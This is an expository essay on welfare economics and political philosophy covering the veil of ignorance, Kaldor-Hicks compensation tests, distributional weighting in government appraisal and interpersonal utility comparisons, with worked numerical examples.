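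A slightly more cautious observer picks Q, and a slightly less cautious one picks P, so the argument needs a particular level of caution. Buchak finds it by considering how we take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether it's a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would help a spasm greatly but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give mild relief for a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice, because he could reasonably refuse the risk. She concludes that people behind the veil should be as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident is too cautious, but Buchak admits we may not be able to say exactly where the limit is.

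*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that this approach can override what everyone wants when the policies themselves are risky. Suppose a safe policy gives Ann 4 and Bob 10.1, while a risky one gives Bob 10 and lets a coin toss decide whether Ann gets 10 or 0. Suppose also that everyone weights a possible gain by the square of its probability. Ann then values the coin toss at only 2.5, so she and Bob both prefer the safe policy. An observer with an equal chance of being either of them values the safe policy at 4 + 1/4 × 6.1 = 5.525. The risky policy gives her a three-quarters chance of 10, which she values at 9/16 × 10 = 5.625, so she chooses it even though Ann and Bob both prefer the safe one. This is a serious problem for a rule whose appeal comes from respecting people's attitudes to risk.

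Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the assumption of equal chances instead. If the positions are social classes, the chance of being in one depends on its size, so the parties would need to know, for example, how many unskilled workers there would be under each principle. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for every principle. Buchak has argued that knowing the sizes of classes would not make the parties biased. Weithman replies that principles for a society's basic structure must reflect more demanding ideals than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out using such information.

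### Could one principle be better for everyone?

If utilitarianism left everybody better off than Rawls's principles, the parties would choose it whatever they thought about risk. A recent defence of utilitarianism uses a model of taxation to argue that it would. Entrepreneurs earn β times as much per hour as unskilled workers, everyone values both income and free time, and a tax on the entrepreneurs goes to the workers. Total well-being is highest at a tax rate of (β − 1)/2β, and the rate attributed to Rawls is twice as high. When β is above 3, both groups do better under the utilitarian rate.

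This result holds only because the rate assigned to Rawls is too high. With β = 4, the rates are 37.5% and, for Rawls, 75%. Entrepreneurs work less as the tax rises, and revenue peaks at 50%. Cutting the rate from 75% to 50% would help both groups, so concern for the workers can't justify 75%. The model's formulas also imply that the workers work a negative number of hours. If hours can't be negative, the workers live entirely on the tax revenue, and the difference principle selects 50%. The workers then do better than at 37.5% and the entrepreneurs do worse, so the two principles conflict again.

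Another version of this defence gives the disadvantaged group greater needs. Suppose entrepreneurs need 4 units of goods to make full use of their liberties, workers need 6, and there are 10 units to share. The difference principle gives each group 5, which leaves the workers short. The utilitarian sum gives the entrepreneurs 4 and the workers 6, if goods are worth more to people who still lack what they need. But in Sen's example, the man's disability made income less useful to him, and the sum gave him less of it. So whether utilitarianism helps disadvantaged people depends on whether their disadvantage makes extra goods more or less useful to them.

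### Why the dispute has stalled

| | Harsanyi | Rawls | Buchak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being each person | Equal | Unknown | Equal |
| What the parties compare | Utilities on a common scale | Levels of primary goods | Utilities on a common scale |
| How they choose | Highest expected utility | Best worst outcome | Expected utility, weighted for caution |
| Choice among P, Q and R | P | Q | P and Q tie if chances are squared |

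The veil takes information away from the parties, but it doesn't determine how they should choose without it. Harsanyi thought impartiality meant giving everyone's interests equal weight, so he gave the observer an equal chance of being each person. Rawls wanted terms that everyone could accept, including whoever did worst, so he had the parties make a binding agreement without knowing the odds. Both conclusions depend mostly on the conditions set for the choice.

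Harsanyi's argument about how to choose under uncertainty is stronger than Rawls's, because ignorance alone is a poor reason to act as though the worst will happen. But this doesn't answer Rawls's moral objection. Someone who thinks it is wrong to leave Cal with 1 so that Ana and Ben can have 9 each will not accept an argument that begins by treating the three lives as possible outcomes for one person.

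### What people choose in experiments

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would agree on the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested this on 145 American and Canadian students. The students learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom.

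After a test of their understanding, each student used a principle to choose among several income distributions, then drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned an income class and a payment, and showed what the student would have earned under the other principles. The students did this four times. Then, before they knew which income they would get, they discussed the principles in groups and tried to agree unanimously on one.

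The groups reached agreement, and they overwhelmingly chose the highest average with a floor. For Ana, Ben and Cal, this principle gives Q if the floor is 3 and P if it is 1. It resembles the mixed view that Rawls had found hard to argue against.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report in *Choosing Justice* that researchers repeated the experiment in Poland. Most of the Polish groups also reached agreement, and the favoured principle was the same. In a later American experiment, 470 participants ranked the four principles from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the floor principle's average rank was 1.59. Only 58% of participants had favoured their group's eventual choice before the discussion, so many groups chose a principle that some members had not initially wanted.

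These results count against Rawls's prediction, but they don't test maximin under his conditions. The worst outcome was a small payment rather than slavery, and people who draw slips from a bag can guess the odds. The results don't refute Harsanyi either. His observer maximises average utility, not average income. Because extra money usually matters more to poor people, she might also want an income floor.

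The experiment's veil of ignorance was also incomplete, because the students still knew about their own lives. Those whose parents paid a larger share of their college costs were slightly less likely to support the floor (a correlation of −0.19), and those who relied more on loans were slightly more likely to support it (0.15).

Attitudes to risk explained little about which principles the students supported. Frohlich and colleagues measured these attitudes by asking the students to price lottery tickets, and found only one weak correlation (0.17), in which students who were more willing to take risks gave slightly more support to Rawls's principle. This was unexpected, because if people behind the veil were simply insuring themselves against bad luck, the cautious students should have favoured it.

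In the five studies reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023), 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than those who did, and neither risk attitudes nor political views adequately explained the difference. Those who didn't know their position also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them. The only other choice was to maximise the group's total, with no option like the floor that was popular with the students, so the two sets of results are compatible.

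Frohlich and Oppenheimer hope that experiments will allow cumulative progress in ethics. They argue that a philosopher reasoning alone cannot foresee how a diverse group would balance its members' interests. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know what people would choose behind a veil. But the experimental results tell us what is just only if justice is whatever impartial people would agree to, and an experiment can't establish that. If Cal has a claim to more than 1, he still has it after a group of strangers, none of whom knew who they would be, votes unanimously for P.

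## Whether winners could compensate losers

Harsanyi's observer must put everyone's utility on one scale, and Rawls's parties must compare people by their primary goods. In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks wanted to recommend reforms such as the repeal of the Corn Laws without making either comparison.

Like the economist Arthur Pigou, Kaldor divided welfare economics into a part about production and a part about distribution. If a reform's winners could compensate its losers, the reform has increased what there is to share, and he thought economists could recommend it for that reason alone.

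### Two tests and two measures

Coate (1999), in *An Efficiency Approach to the Evaluation of Policy Changes*, defines the tests for a change from x to y. The change passes Kaldor's test if some redistribution starting from y would make somebody better off than in x and nobody worse off. It passes Hicks's 1940 test if no redistribution starting from x would make somebody better off than in y and nobody worse off.

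A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could afford to compensate the losers after the change. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to do without it. Lozada (2021) proves that a change passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse change fails Kaldor's. Both tests assume that making the payments costs nothing.

Economists usually apply the tests with money, and they can put a price on a change in two ways. A person's compensating variation is the most she could give up after the change and still be as well off as she was before it. Her equivalent variation is the least she would need to receive without the change to be as well off as she would be with it.

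Suppose a worker spends his whole income of 100 dollars on bread, and the price of a loaf falls from 1.25 dollars to 1 dollar. He used to buy 80 loaves and can now buy 100. At the new price he could give up 20 dollars and still buy his old 80 loaves, so his compensating variation is 20 dollars. At the old price, 100 loaves would cost 125 dollars, so his equivalent variation is 25 dollars.

If the price went back up, he would need 25 dollars to be as well off as he was with cheap bread. Kaldor's test uses the compensating variation, which is 20 dollars for the worker, and Hicks's uses the equivalent variation, which is 25, so the tests can disagree. If the price cut cost somebody else 22 dollars, it would fail Kaldor's test and pass Hicks's. Undoing the cut would also fail Kaldor's test, because the other person would gain only 22 dollars and the worker would need 25.

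### Adam and Eve's fruit

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a worse problem, which is that a change and its reverse can both pass Kaldor's test. He used a diagram, but a small example with fruit also shows the problem. Suppose Adam and Eve would each rather have one apple and one banana than two of the fruit they already have.

| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 apples | 1 banana |
| y | 1 apple | 2 bananas |

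If we move from x to y, Eve wins and Adam loses. Eve could give Adam one of her bananas. He would then have one apple and one banana, which he likes better than the two apples he started with, and she would still have one banana, as in x. So the move passes the compensation test.

If we move from y back to x, Adam wins and Eve loses. Adam could give Eve an apple. She would then have an apple and a banana, which she prefers to two bananas, and he would have one apple, the same as in y. So this move passes as well, and each situation counts as better than the other. Hicks's test has the opposite problem, since both moves fail it.

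Scitovsky proposed a double test, under which y is better than x only if the move from x to y passes Kaldor's test and the move back fails it. This removes the contradiction, but when both moves pass, the double test ranks neither x nor y above the other.

The double test also depends on distribution. Suppose Eve actually hands over the banana, so that Adam has an apple and a banana and Eve has one banana. Call this outcome z. If Eve likes a banana at least as much as an apple, the move from x to z passes the double test. But y and z contain exactly the same fruit, so the test's result depends on who holds a banana, whereas Kaldor had wanted to judge what there is to share separately from who gets it.

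In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed comparing all the possible distributions at once. Each situation has a utility frontier, the best combinations of utility that Adam and Eve could reach by redistributing its contents. On Samuelson's test, y is better than x only if y's frontier lies entirely outside x's. The test doesn't require comparing Adam's utility with Eve's, since any numbers that preserve each person's own ranking will do. It gives the same answer for y and z, but often the answer is that neither situation is better. The frontiers in the fruit example cross, as they easily can when a reform produces more of one thing and less of another.

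Even when Samuelson's test gives an answer, the answer can be strange. Suppose Adam and Eve each start with an apple and a banana, which they both prefer to three of the same fruit. A change leaves Adam with three apples and Eve with two bananas. Both are worse off, but there is one more apple than before, so dividing the fruit differently could make one of them better off than at the start and the other no worse off. Lozada proves that any change of this kind, with more of one good and no less of any other, passes Kaldor's test even if it hurts everybody. It passes Samuelson's test too. Scitovsky's double test blocks Adam and Eve's change, because reversing it would make both of them better off.

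### Money gains without any new fruit

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that adding up money makes matters worse. The sum of everyone's compensating variations can be positive both for a move from one situation to another and for the move back, even though the two situations contain the same goods and neither passes Kaldor's test against the other.

Suppose there are 6 apples and 21 bananas. Eve eats apples and bananas only in pairs. Adam's satisfaction depends on his number of apples multiplied by his number of bananas. A banana always costs 1 dollar.

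| | Adam | Eve | Price of an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 apples, 20 bananas | 1 apple, 1 banana | 4 dollars |
| y | 1 apple, 16 bananas | 5 apples, 5 bananas | 16 dollars |

Both situations are efficient, and the price in each is the rate at which Adam is just willing to swap bananas for an apple. After a move from x to y, Eve's fruit is worth 85 dollars at the new prices, and her old pair would cost 17, so she gains 68. Adam's fruit is worth 32 dollars. The cheapest way to make him as well off as before is to buy 2.5 apples and 40 bananas for 80 dollars, so he loses 48. The total is a gain of 20 dollars.

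In the move back from y to x, Adam ends up with fruit worth 40 dollars. He could match his satisfaction in y with 2 apples and 8 bananas for 16 dollars, so he gains 24. Eve ends up with one pair worth 5 dollars, and her old five pairs would cost 25, so she loses 20. The total is a gain of 4 dollars.

Neither move adds any fruit, so neither surplus is real. Compensating Adam for the first move would take 40 bananas, and there are only 21. Compensating Eve for the second, while keeping Adam as well off as he was in y, would take 7 apples, and there are only 6. The money figures are calculated as if each person could trade as much as they like at the new prices, which a whole society cannot do.

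Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, argue that economists should stop using the total as a test. A positive total does not guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers. The test avoids contradictions only if all households have almost identical tastes, which real households do not. They also consider the ethical judgements behind the test indefensible. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, they found that the total is never negative for moves between efficient situations, and is generally positive when relative prices change and people substitute one good for another.

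### How often do reversals happen?

Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply that reversals are no reason to give up the method. They trace the numbers in the fruit example to the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who used them in 1980 to attack the compensation test. In their version the goods are wheat and cotton, and an acre can grow a unit of either. Both situations are then wasteful, since Adam could have grown one of each instead of two of the same. If we compare the best that people could do in each situation, neither move passes the test, so there is no reversal. There is also no reversal if the winners actually compensate the losers.

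They also point out that new technology and new infrastructure usually let a society produce more of some things without producing less of others, and in that case a reversal cannot happen. This is plausible for a road but less so for a nature reserve, which provides more birds but less timber. Just and colleagues answer that governments can usually adjust such policies in small steps, so they should look for the best mix instead of choosing between two extremes.

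They also offer a weaker argument, a proof that when production possibilities stay the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer. But the proof measures every payment in the same good, whereas Eve pays in bananas and Adam pays in apples. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their apples plus the square root of their bananas. One of each fruit gives a utility of 2 and two of the same fruit give 1.41, so the reversal still happens, although both people would want more of both fruits if they were richer. The same is true of Adam and Eve in the example of Boadway's paradox.

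The reply is good enough for a project too small to affect prices much, because adding up the money leads to no contradiction if relative prices stay the same. The repeal of the Corn Laws, however, was meant to change the price of bread, and for a reform that large the economist has to hope that the distortion is small.

### What a dollar counts for

Even with fixed prices and no reversals, the compensation test still compares people. In the table for Ana, Ben and Cal, it picked R because Ana would pay 100 dollars for a unit of utility and the others would pay 10. Suppose Ana would also pay only 10, while everyone's utilities stayed the same.

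| Change | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q to P | +30 | +40 | −30 | **+40** |
| Q to R | +40 | −30 | −20 | −10 |

The choice moves from R to P, which also has the highest total utility. The only change in anyone's life under any of the plans is that Ana will now pay less for the same benefit.

In *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, Nyborg compares the problem to prices in different currencies. A Norwegian can compare two computers priced in kroner without knowing the exchange rate, but she needs it to compare a computer in Oslo with one in New York. Similarly, what Ben would pay for each of two projects shows which he prefers, but comparing his gain with Ana's requires knowing how much a dollar matters to each of them. Adding up the dollars gives the total gain in utility only if an extra dollar matters equally to everyone.

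The evidence suggests that an extra dollar does not matter equally to rich and poor people. Nyborg cites Richard Layard and colleagues, who used happiness surveys from 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They found that when a household's income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar to it falls by about 1.26%. On that estimate, a dollar would matter ten times as much to Ben as to Ana if she had about six times his income.

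Kaldor's test establishes only that winners could compensate losers and doesn't measure utility, but Kaldor also wanted to recommend reforms that pass it. Coate asks why this possibility should justify imposing the losses. Treating it as a justification means judging that the winners' gains matter more, and he sees no compelling reason to make that judgement.

Lozada illustrates this with theft. Suppose Cal would sell his bicycle for 50 dollars and Ana would pay 80 for it. If Ana steals it, she could compensate him and still gain, so the theft passes the test, leaving aside its effect on other people's behaviour. But if Ana would sell her bicycle for 50 dollars and Cal has only 10, his stealing it fails the test, however badly he needs it.

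Using dollars as the unit also matters in another way. *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis* (Ellerman, 2014) takes an example from the economist David Friedman, in which Mary has an apple worth 50 cents to her and a dollar to John, who buys it for 75 cents. In dollar terms, moving the apple to John creates 50 cents of value, while moving the 75 cents to Mary creates none because, in Friedman's words, "One dollar is worth the same number of dollars to everyone: one."

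Ellerman measures the same trade in apples. The 75 cents are worth three quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, so giving Mary the money creates three quarters of an apple of value. Moving the apple creates none, because an apple is worth one apple to everyone. An economist measuring in apples would therefore call the payment efficient and the transfer of the apple mere redistribution, the reverse of the result in money. A change of unit alone should not reverse the result, for the same reason that theorists impose invariance conditions on rules that use utilities.

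Both halves of the trade pass Kaldor's original test, which allows payment in any good. If John hands over 75 cents and gets nothing, Mary could compensate him with the apple, and both would be better off than at the start. Measuring in money singles out only the half that gives the apple to whoever will pay more dollars for it.

### Do losses even out?

Someone who loses from one project may gain from the next. If the government approves every project whose benefits in dollars exceed its costs, and the winners and losers are different people each time, then nearly everyone could come out ahead in the long run without the paperwork of compensating the losers from each project.

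The argument that losses even out over time is a good defence when luck decides who wins. It fails when the same people keep winning, which the test makes more likely by favouring those who can pay more. Suppose a city builds one park a year. A rich district would pay 5 million dollars to have it and a poor district would pay 1 million, although people would enjoy it just as much in either place. The rich district gets the first park, and it gets the second too if its residents would still pay more than the poor district. Checking whether losses even out requires a record of who has lost, which the total doesn't include.

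A more common defence is that the government can handle distribution through taxes and benefits. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Ellerman quotes, thought that if distribution is the job of another branch of government, economists can use the compensation test "with a good conscience". They can choose the projects that produce the most, and parliament can share out the proceeds.

Arnold Harberger also objected to the obvious alternative of giving poor people's gains more weight. Suppose a project costs rich households 100 dollars and benefits poor ones by 80. A large enough weight on the poor households' gains would justify the project. But if a cash payment could take the same 100 dollars from the rich and deliver 90 to the poor, the poor would do better with the cash. The project is worth considering only if cash payments would deliver less than 80.

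Harberger is right that a weighted total can approve a wasteful way of helping the poor. By the same reasoning, a project that fails the unweighted test may be the best way available. Real taxes have administrative costs and change how much people work, so the cash payment may well deliver only 60. Coate would therefore have economists compare a policy with the feasible alternatives and reject it if one of them is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Whether to help those particular people at all would remain a separate judgement.

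The defence also assumes that parliament will act. Nyborg notes that a regional council may choose the projects while the national parliament sets taxes, and that control of either may change before anyone adjusts the taxes. A councillor who approves a road because taxes could compensate the poor for its effects has no power to raise those taxes. If she expects no compensation, she has to count the losses the road will cause when she judges it.

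### Weights in government appraisal

A dollar or a pound is worth more to some people than to others, and governments that want to correct for this can multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight. For Ana, Ben and Cal, the weights would be the utility each gets from a dollar, which is 0.01 for Ana and 0.1 for the others. The move from Q to P is then worth 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, and the move from Q to R is worth 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. These are the differences in total utility between the plans, so with these weights the compensation test becomes the utilitarian sum.

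The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on judging proposals that use public money, contains a formula for such weights:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Anyone who uses the weights must also show the unweighted result.

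Suppose the national median income is 40,000 pounds. A scheme brings benefits of 10 million pounds to households with a median income of 80,000 and imposes costs of 2 million on households with a median income of 20,000. Its unweighted net value is 8 million. The formula gives the richer group a weight of 0.5^1.3 = 0.406 and the poorer group a weight of 2^1.3 = 2.462. The weighted net value is 0.406 × 10 − 2.462 × 2, or about −0.9 million, so the scheme's weighted costs exceed its weighted benefits.

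The exponent matters a great deal here. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for it.

| Exponent | Weight, richer group | Weight, poorer group | Net value (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | +8.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | +1.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 2.46 | −0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.83 | −2.1 |

The Treasury uses two of these values. When it compares costs and benefits in different years, it assumes 1.0 for the same quantity, on the grounds that people in the future will be richer. With that figure, the scheme would have a positive value. Officials need not decide on this result alone, because the Green Book tells them to consider effects they cannot price and not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold.

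The weights also depend only on adjusted income, so the disabled man in Sen's example would get the same weight as a healthy person with his income, even though money does less for him. And because the exponent describes only how useful money is, the formula doesn't give the worse-off the extra priority that prioritarians want.

In the United States, the main guidance is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issues to the agencies that write federal regulations. The November 2023 version let agencies use weights based on the value of extra income (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*). In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the office to revoke that version and bring back the one from September 2003 (White House, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). In April 2025,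 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes with the one from 1992.

Some American rules exist mainly to move money from one group to another. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the White House's requirements for cost-benefit analysis, according to Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*. If every dollar counts the same, taking a dollar from Ana and giving it to Cal adds up to zero before administrative costs, so an unweighted total cannot show whether such a rule is a good idea.

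Officials can also leave the weights out and report each group's gains and losses separately. Blomquist (2025), in *Advice on Guidance*, favours showing these alongside the overall total so that decision-makers can weigh the two themselves. This is more transparent than a single weighted figure, and it keeps a disputed exponent out of the calculation. But a minister who reads that a scheme brings the well-off 10 million pounds and costs the poor 2 million still has to decide whether the gain outweighs the loss. If she approves it, she implicitly values a pound to the poor at no more than five times a pound to the well-off.

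## Where a common scale could come from

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that science could not determine how a minister should weigh pounds to the rich against pounds to the poor. He was criticizing a standard argument for redistribution. Many economists had concluded that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total utility, because the more a person has of anything, the less she values a little more of it.

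Robbins (1932), in his essay on the nature of economic science, accepted the premise, which is about how one person ranks her own uses of money, but rejected the conclusion because it compares two people. If you and I disagree about which of two goods A prefers, we can ask him, or offer him both and see which he chooses. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from 1,000 pounds than B gets from 2,000, asking won't help, because each may insist that he feels more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a man who was sure that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. He thought we could be indignant at this claim but could not refute it.

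This argument raises three doubts. Comparisons between people may be meaningless, so that there is no fact about whether A or B is more satisfied. There may be a fact that nobody can discover. Or the comparison may be an ethical choice, so that treating two people as equally capable of satisfaction is a decision about how to treat them. Robbins called such comparisons "essentially normative". To answer these doubts, one needs a definition of the common scale for the first, evidence for the second, and a moral argument for the third.

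At least some comparisons of well-being between people seem meaningful. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that their own lives are better than the life of an average slave in ancient Rome. They also imagine a donor who gives 5 dollars towards mosquito nets because he is sure that he loses far less than a child gains. Multiplying Cal's utilities by ten without changing his choices shows that preferences among gambles don't supply a common scale, but something else could still supply one.

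The doubt about whether we can know how people's satisfaction compares is more serious, but Robbins set the standard of proof too high. We can't look into another person's mind to measure their satisfaction, or even to check that they feel anything. We infer that other people have feelings from what they do and how similar they are to us, and the same evidence supports rough comparisons of their satisfaction.

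In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied to the claim about ethics. The judgement that Ana would gain more than Cal would lose doesn't imply that anyone should help Ana. Someone who wants to raise the lowest utility can agree with it and still help Cal. Ng concluded that the judgement is about facts, even if it is uncertain. Robbins himself made a similar point when he said that proving a policy would increase total satisfaction would not prove that anyone ought to adopt it.

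Robbins did not object to redistribution. He thought people could defend it on grounds of convenience or moral obligation, and in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* he called the practical implications of his differences with Harrod "very slender". But a planner needs a common scale, and philosophers and economists have proposed several.

### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi's observer puts everyone on one scale by imagining living each person's life with that person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman illustrate this with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena can also ask whether she would rather be herself, with her own tastes, eating meat, or Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish. Philosophers call her answers extended preferences. Her ranking of such lives could supply the level comparisons that maximin needs, and her choices among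 gambles between them could supply the difference comparisons that the utilitarian sum needs.

Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can prefer to be Laurence even if that is impossible, just as a sick person can prefer to be well even if she knows she will never recover. They also compare the preference to a belief about oneself. The philosopher John Perry describes knowing that somebody in a supermarket was spilling sugar before realising that he was doing it himself. Thinking "I am making a mess" is different from thinking that a certain shopper is making one. In the same way, wanting to be Laurence is different from wanting Makena and Laurence to be the same person.

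The more damaging objection is that people rank lives differently. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's. He knows that as an adviser he would not care about knowledge as he does now, but he does care about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference, so which of them is better off depends on whose ranking we use.

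Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear if we described the lives fully enough. He argued that upbringing, biology and other causes explain why people have different preferences, so if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone should rank the lives the same way. Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

Suppose your age determines how much you care about comfort compared with excitement. One formula for your preferences multiplies the logarithm of comfort by your age divided by 100, multiplies the logarithm of excitement by one minus that fraction, and adds the two. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, you score 3.81 at age 30 and 3.93 at age 60. That doesn't mean you would prefer to be older, because age only affects how you weigh comfort against excitement, and the formula doesn't include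 any preference about age itself. If we divide the formula by your age over 100, it ranks combinations of comfort and excitement the same way at any given age, but you now score higher at 30, with 12.70 compared with 6.55 at 60.

In the same way, a formula that included every cause of people's preferences would be the same for everyone, but it would not give Harsanyi the single ranking he needed, because it would contain one ranking for people with an academic's history and another for people with an adviser's.

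Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find that combining the different rankings leads to a problem like Arrow's, and they recommend dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their 2016 paper raises further difficulties. Suppose most people, imagining Makena's life, would still rather eat fish, perhaps because they disapprove of meat. The combined ranking may then count Makena as better off with fish, against her own preference.

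We could instead count one life as better than another only if everybody ranks it higher. But then one person who thought education was a curse could prevent an educated life from counting as better than an otherwise identical uneducated one. Or we could insist that fully rational people would agree, because they would know which life is better. That is circular if the theory explains which life is better by what rational people prefer.

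Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences can't be the basis of comparisons between people. Imagining someone else's life can still be a good way to gather evidence about how well it goes, but then the standard for what counts as going well has to come from elsewhere.

### The same top and bottom for everyone

Relative utilitarianism avoids this by scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1, so the unit is the distance between a person's worst option and their best. One attraction is that everybody has the same potential influence on the result. Another, noted in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that people cannot gain influence by reporting enormous utilities.

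For Ana, Ben and Cal, this rule picked P. Suppose we add a plan S, with utilities of 6 for Ana, −61 for Ben and 1 for Cal. S is the worst plan for Ben and ties for worst for the other two, so nobody would choose it.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, without S | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | |
| Ben, with S | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sum, without S | **1.75** | 1.43 | 1.33 | |
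| Sum, with S | 1.75 | 1.94 | **2.23** | 0 |

Adding S changes the winner from P to R. Without S, Ben's utilities ran from 2 to 9, so the 7 units he loses by moving from P to R were his entire range and counted as 1. With S, his utilities run from −61 to 9, and the same loss counts as only 0.1. Ana and Cal gain 0.25 and 0.33 from the move, which together are less than 1 but more than 0.1. Anyone who can add a disaster for Ben to the list can reduce his influence on the choice among the other plans.

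Some extra options don't have this effect. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, call an option comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. Adding a comparable option doesn't change anyone's range, so it doesn't change the ranking of the other options. S is not comparable to P, Q and R because no lottery over them is as bad for Ben as S.

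Peitler and Schlag distinguish two versions of the rule. One uses the best and worst options currently available, and the other uses the best and worst of all possible options, including unavailable ones. They show why the difference matters with an example by Pearce, in which a planner chooses between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

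If we scale utilities using only x and y, the extra toy is worth one unit to each of the four children, and the fifth child's life is also worth one unit to him. The totals are 4 for x and 1 for y, so the planner lets him die to give the others one more toy each. If we also include the possible options in which one of the other children dies instead, each child's range runs from dying to having 1,001 toys. One more toy is then a tiny fraction of that range, so y has the higher total.

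In this case the version with all possible options is clearly better, and adding S to today's list would not affect it if S already counted as possible. But someone has to decide what counts as possible. If we include a torture for Ben that nobody would ever inflict, all his ordinary gains and losses shrink on the common scale. Peitler and Schlag object to a related theory because a planner who could handpick the relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision. Their own theory takes the set of possible options as given, so whoever applies it still has to decide what to include.

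Even with a fixed set, the scale is more plausible for differences than for levels. Ana's 6 under Q and Cal's 1 under P both become 0, so if we read the scaled numbers as levels, Ana and Cal count as equally badly off. The scale also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake over the whole range.

Greaves and Lederman briefly suggest using positions in people's rankings instead, much as the Borda count does. This would give both levels and differences, but they would depend on which options are listed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports the objection that there is no natural way to count options, and that if we include lotteries, infinitely many options rank above and below any option in the middle.

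### Measuring happiness

Ng argues that we should measure happiness directly instead of constructing a scale from preferences. He defines happiness as enjoyment minus suffering, and thinks most people want money and almost everything else only as a means to it. He finds a purely ordinal view incredible, because anyone can tell that the difference between an ordinary day and the same day with an ant bite is smaller than the difference between the ant bite and being in a pool of sulphuric acid. Happiness also has a natural zero, when a person is neither enjoying nor suffering.

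Ng uses the smallest change a person can notice as a common unit. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth treated it as self-evident that just-noticeable increases in pleasure count equally for everyone. Ng derived this from other axioms and added an allowance for how long a pleasure lasts. If he is right, we can count noticeable steps up from zero, which gives levels, differences and even ratios. A planner could then use any of the rules discussed so far, including those that require a zero point.

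But people who notice smaller changes don't necessarily have stronger feelings. Suppose Ana can distinguish 100 steps between misery and bliss and Cal can distinguish only 20. On Ng's scale, taking Ana from misery to bliss counts five times as much as doing the same for Cal. Her feelings may be five times as strong, or she may just be better at telling similar feelings apart.

Surveys of happiness or life satisfaction are easier to carry out, but we have to assume that people use the answers in the same way. To compare levels, a 7 from Ana has to mean the same as a 7 from Cal. To compare differences, the steps must also be equal in size. Suppose Ben and Cal would both answer 5 under one policy, while Ben would answer 3 and Cal 6 under another. The first policy has the higher total, 10 against 9. But if the step from 5 to 6 is really three times as large as the steps below it, Cal's 6 should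 count as 8, and the second policy's total rises to 11. We can't determine from their answers alone whether the steps are equal. Estimates of how much a dollar matters to rich and poor households, like the one by Layard and colleagues, need the same kind of assumption when they rely on survey answers.

Happiness may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ng cites evidence that lottery winners are no happier than other people, and that quadriplegics are only slightly less happy than healthy people. He takes this to show how badly people predict their own happiness. The finding about quadriplegics could equally support Sen's point about the cheerful disabled man.

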